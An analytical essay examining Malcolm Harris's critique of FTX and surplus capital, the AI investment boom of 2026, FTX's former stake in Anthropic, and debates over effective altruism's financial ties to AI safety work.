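Of these ideas, longtermism is the least likely to have pushed Bankman-Fried toward fraud, if any did. At Jane Street he cared mostly about animals in factory farms. Alameda got its exemption in FTX's code in 2019, but the FTX Future Fund didn't open until 2022. He may have accepted longtermism well before he funded it, but he had learned utilitarianism from his parents and believed in earning to give from the start.

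### Where Harris parts from the critics

Morris and Harris partly agree. Morris writes that "children of Palo Alto" learn to dread being average, and Harris told WNYC Studios that the town's achievement culture heavily pressures its children "to deserve what they get." Earning to give would appeal to a young man raised this way because it lets him treat a high salary as proof of merit.

But Harris thinks what founders believe usually matters less than what they build and whose money they use. If he is right, longtermism can't be the main cause of FTX. He hasn't said this himself, but it can be inferred from his general position, and one of his remarks strongly supports it. Discussing Leland Stanford and Musk with Liu (2023), in *A History of Capitalism in Palo Alto*, he said the economy needs such men to put large amounts of capital to work, and "in fact needs them to be scammers and con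 men." On this view, investors had money to place and wanted an exciting story. Bankman-Fried's happened to be about saving the world, but he would have told them a different one if effective altruism hadn't existed.

Harris therefore disagrees with Morris, who blames the philosophy itself, and with Matthews, who thinks the movement needed to mature. He is closer to Crary, who calls the alleged fraud "a sideshow," but she spends most of her article arguing against longtermists' moral theory, which Harris would probably consider a waste of effort. The ​view closest to his appears in a New Republic article on FTX, which holds that there is "no ethical or nonharmful way to make a billion dollars." The weakness of that position is that it condemns all billionaires equally, even though most haven't taken their customers' deposits. Gary Kamiya made a related complaint in his *New York Times* review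 of *Palo Alto*, where he wrote that Harris presents capitalism as a "totalizing system that represses human agency" (quoted with disapproval in 48 Hills, 2023).

FTX's subsidiaries provide a rough test of how much moral philosophy and surplus capital mattered. American derivatives regulators supervised LedgerX, and Japanese law required FTX Japan to keep customers' assets separate. Both had the same owner as the rest of FTX, with the same beliefs and venture money, but their customers' assets were still there after the bankruptcy, and FTX Japan reopened withdrawals in February 2023. Custody rules seem to have mattered more than either philosophy or capital. Harris could fairly answer that capital also influences the rules, and Bankman-Fried did spend much of 2022 lobbying Congress over crypto regulation.

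## What does Harris's account imply about AI and the money behind AI safety?

Harris saw AI as a repeat of crypto. In *Palo Alto* he writes that no artificial superintelligence is emerging and that there is "just capitalism." Soon after the book came out in early 2023, he told Chen it had been funny to watch the hype move from crypto to AI, as the same people claimed expertise in both and repeated the same lines. He called the sequence "farce, farce, then super-farce." He also said AI was "not actually useful for any real practical economic purpose."

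Chen disagreed. His sister worked in communications for nonprofits and could see the software automating her out of a job. Harris answered with an Isaac Asimov story in which people have relied on calculators for so long that anyone who can add in his head looks like a genius. Some writers he had talked to expected something similar and thought they would one day earn $100 an hour for writing competent sentences.

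In May 2023 Harris told Tumin that the career of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "more or less a series of catastrophes" that finance had turned into successes. That description fits Altman's first company, the location-sharing app Loopt, which never caught on and sold for $43 million in 2012, but it no longer fits OpenAI.

Harris has mostly talked about other subjects since 2023, and he doesn't appear to have defended or withdrawn the claim he made that year. Hames (2024), in *Fear and Loathing in Silicon Valley*, interviewed him about military technology and the tech industry's turn to the right. In 2025 he gave interviews about his book *What's Left* to the climate news outlet Drilled and to Palumbo-Liu, whose interview is also titled *What's Left*. AI doesn't come up in the published text of either. He told Palumbo-Liu that his next project was about convenience.

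The claim was wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Expert forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they scored 94 percent by September. Some of the paying customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, but it's hard to see how that could account for most of $100 billion a year.

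Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects dismissals like Harris's from left-wing writers, including one who insists that language models will never "understand" anything. Harris's dismissal failed more clearly than that one because customers can settle whether a product is useful, while people can argue about understanding indefinitely. The "just capitalism" of *Palo Alto* isn't an alternative to superintelligence, since companies looking for profit might well build one.

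### Does surplus capital explain the boom?

Harris's claim about surplus capital is separate and has held up better. It doesn't require the product to be useless. In his own history, Harris calls Leland Stanford's railroad a pyramid scheme, even though it ran trains.

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, at July's rate, is less than a sixth of that. The comparison is a little unfair because data centers last for years and the four companies have AI income of their own, but investors are clearly paying for potential. Tech stocks have soared since 2022, while tech companies' share of the profits of America's 500 biggest listed firms has hardly moved, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in *The AI Bubble Covered in The Atlantic*.

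New Left Review examines the lending behind a huge Meta data center in Louisiana. Outside investors put up most of the money, and Meta leases the center on terms that let it leave if the promised superintelligence doesn't arrive. A financial analyst quoted in the article attributes such deals to a massive need for capital, companies that don't want to hold the risk, and "dry powder," cash that investors have ready to spend. This dry powder is roughly what Harris means by surplus capital.

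American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) gives a more conspiratorial explanation, that investors deliberately engineered the bubble in pursuit of the largest stock-market payday in history. Harris's explanation doesn't require a plot, since he thinks money with nowhere to go produces this behavior anyway. The American Affairs essay also argues that the boom must collapse unless AI makes its users hugely more productive. National statistics don't show such a gain so far. Output per hour in American businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, at the low end of its recent range, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). This is weak evidence against AI's usefulness, because even if customers got $200 billion of benefit from their $100 billion, all of it in the United States, that would be less than 1 percent of the economy.

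Investors became nervous in the autumn. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). Reuters (November 2026) cited worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. The sell-off favors Harris's account, because investors would have been less shocked if they had been asking hard questions about returns all along. But shares in useful industries crash too, as railroad shares repeatedly did.

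Surplus capital therefore explains the early money and the loose lending quite well, but it explains the $100 billion poorly, since customers are spending that money because they want the product.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

The best single example for Harris's theory is Anthropic's April 2022 funding round, which he seems never to have mentioned. Anthropic was about a year old and had no product on sale when it raised $580 million, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies. The round moved crypto money into AI about ten months before Harris joked, in early 2023, about crypto experts turning into AI experts overnight.

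The Anthropic stake was also the kind of bet Harris makes fun of, and it paid off. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 in two batches, for $884 million and $452 million, together about 2.7 times their original cost. The buyers included an Abu Dhabi state investment company and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer. The sales were a real help to creditors, but they supplied no more than about 9 percent of the $14.7 billion or more that the estate expected to distribute.

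The shares would have been worth far more later. The estate held just under 8 percent of Anthropic when it began to sell, and in February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion. Ignoring the new shares that Anthropic issued in between, the stake would have been worth:

0.078 × $380 billion ≈ $30 billion

The new shares would have reduced this a good deal. But twenty bets of $500 million cost $10 billion, so this one winner could probably have covered all twenty even if the other nineteen had become worthless. That makes Harris's imaginary investor, who prefers a wild plan to a good bookstore, look less foolish. The estate was still right to sell, because its creditors' money had already been gambled once without their agreement.

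### Effective altruists and Anthropic

Harris appears not to have commented publicly on who pays for AI safety, though other critics have said a great deal about it, especially since Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026.

Some of the early money for AI safety came from FTX. The estate's lawyers found that FTX had paid $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. The FTX Future Fund also announced $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. In September 2022 the fund ran a contest offering up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its staff's minds about AI. The staff put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI at 15 percent, and they were willing to pay for arguments that the figure should be much lower or much higher. They resigned seven weeks later without awarding a prize.

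Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are older than FTX's money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of AI safety, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. When Anthropic introduced the trustees in 2023, one of them, Zach Robinson, was running the American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organization. Despite these ties, Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism.

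The stock-market listing could turn the connections into a lot of money. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, *Fortune* (October 2026) reported in an article on its share structure. Suppose that they own a tenth of the company between them and that it is worth February's $380 billion. The pledges would then come to:

0.8 × 0.1 × $380 billion ≈ $30 billion

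By comparison, Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. At that rate, $30 billion would last about 24 years. Nobody knows how much of the founders' money will go to effective altruist causes, but even a small part would change the movement's finances.

In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its listing to bring the movement many billions of dollars. Torres worries that the movement's leaders can't be trusted to spend the money well, citing among other examples the $18.5 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organization spent on an Oxfordshire manor for conferences. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects that the movement is too close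 to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It notes that Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, to considerable uproar. The hiring is startling, but one administrative job reveals little about where the money goes. It also isn't suspicious in itself for people who worry about AI to pay others who share that worry, just as cancer charities mostly pay cancer researchers. The problem arises when AI safety researchers are supposed to judge a company whose shares made their donors rich.

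MacAskill has partly answered these critics, though he wasn't replying to them. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urges the movement to look well beyond traditional AI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. His list of neglected problems includes the concentration of power among a few people, which is close to what left-wing critics want effective altruists to worry about. Donors who own Anthropic shares would give a better answer by funding people who want to limit the company's power.

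### Does the money discredit the warnings?

A donor's interest can influence which risks researchers study, whom institutes hire and which remedies sound reasonable. Someone who owns shares in an AI company will probably find it easier to fund tests of its models than a campaign to shut it down. None of this shows that a risk is unreal. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* treats the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (ERL) as absurd and expresses unease that so many people who fear AI believe them, but rightly concludes that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine." Some of the warnings come from people outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers.

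It isn't clear whether the donors would profit from more alarm about AI or less. Someone who owns Anthropic shares gains if people believe AI is enormously powerful, but loses if they become frightened enough to ban it. The movement has accordingly drawn opposite accusations. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration attacking effective altruists for spreading "doom" about AI, while Williams thinks they are too friendly with the industry to stop it.

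The later work of one FTX grantee also counts against the idea that the grants simply bought opinions. The Center for AI Safety, which took the $6.5 million, later launched AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams's attack. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has written there that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction. FTX had collapsed long before then and couldn't have cut off the money, so this is only modest evidence of independence. The contest is better evidence, because the fund offered to pay for arguments against its own beliefs while it still had the money. But its staff chose the questions and would have judged the answers.

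Jacob Coxon's case is harder to explain for anyone who thinks money motivates the warnings about AI. In September 2026 he quit Anthropic, where he helped train new models, and said that the AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. He left two months before his shares were due to vest, according to Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, thinks effective altruists orchestrated the publicity, and says Coxon feared AI long before he joined Anthropic. Even if Goertzel is right about the publicity, Coxon acted against his own financial interest.

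Harris's more useful challenge is about actions. His reasoning about hippies and missiles, in an interview with Marsh and Pareene of The New Republic, suggests that if people who worry about AI spend all day building the most powerful models, the models are what matter. This is an inference from his view of the Cold War, but a natural one, and it is a stronger criticism of Anthropic than anything about its donors.

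Anthropic's usual defense is that others would build powerful AI anyway, so it's better to have careful people at the front. Harris can't easily dismiss this, since he also thinks that if one person doesn't fill a role, someone else will. He told Drilled about a Shell conference where a man from the company explained that when climate pressure makes Shell give up an oil well, it sells the well to someone else, who pumps the oil. Harris concludes that people have to make such decisions collectively, not that Shell should keep the well, and two of the three strategies in *What's Left* rely on governments to regulate or own the industry. Applied to AI, that would mean rules that bind every company, which a careful company could support without giving up its place at the front.
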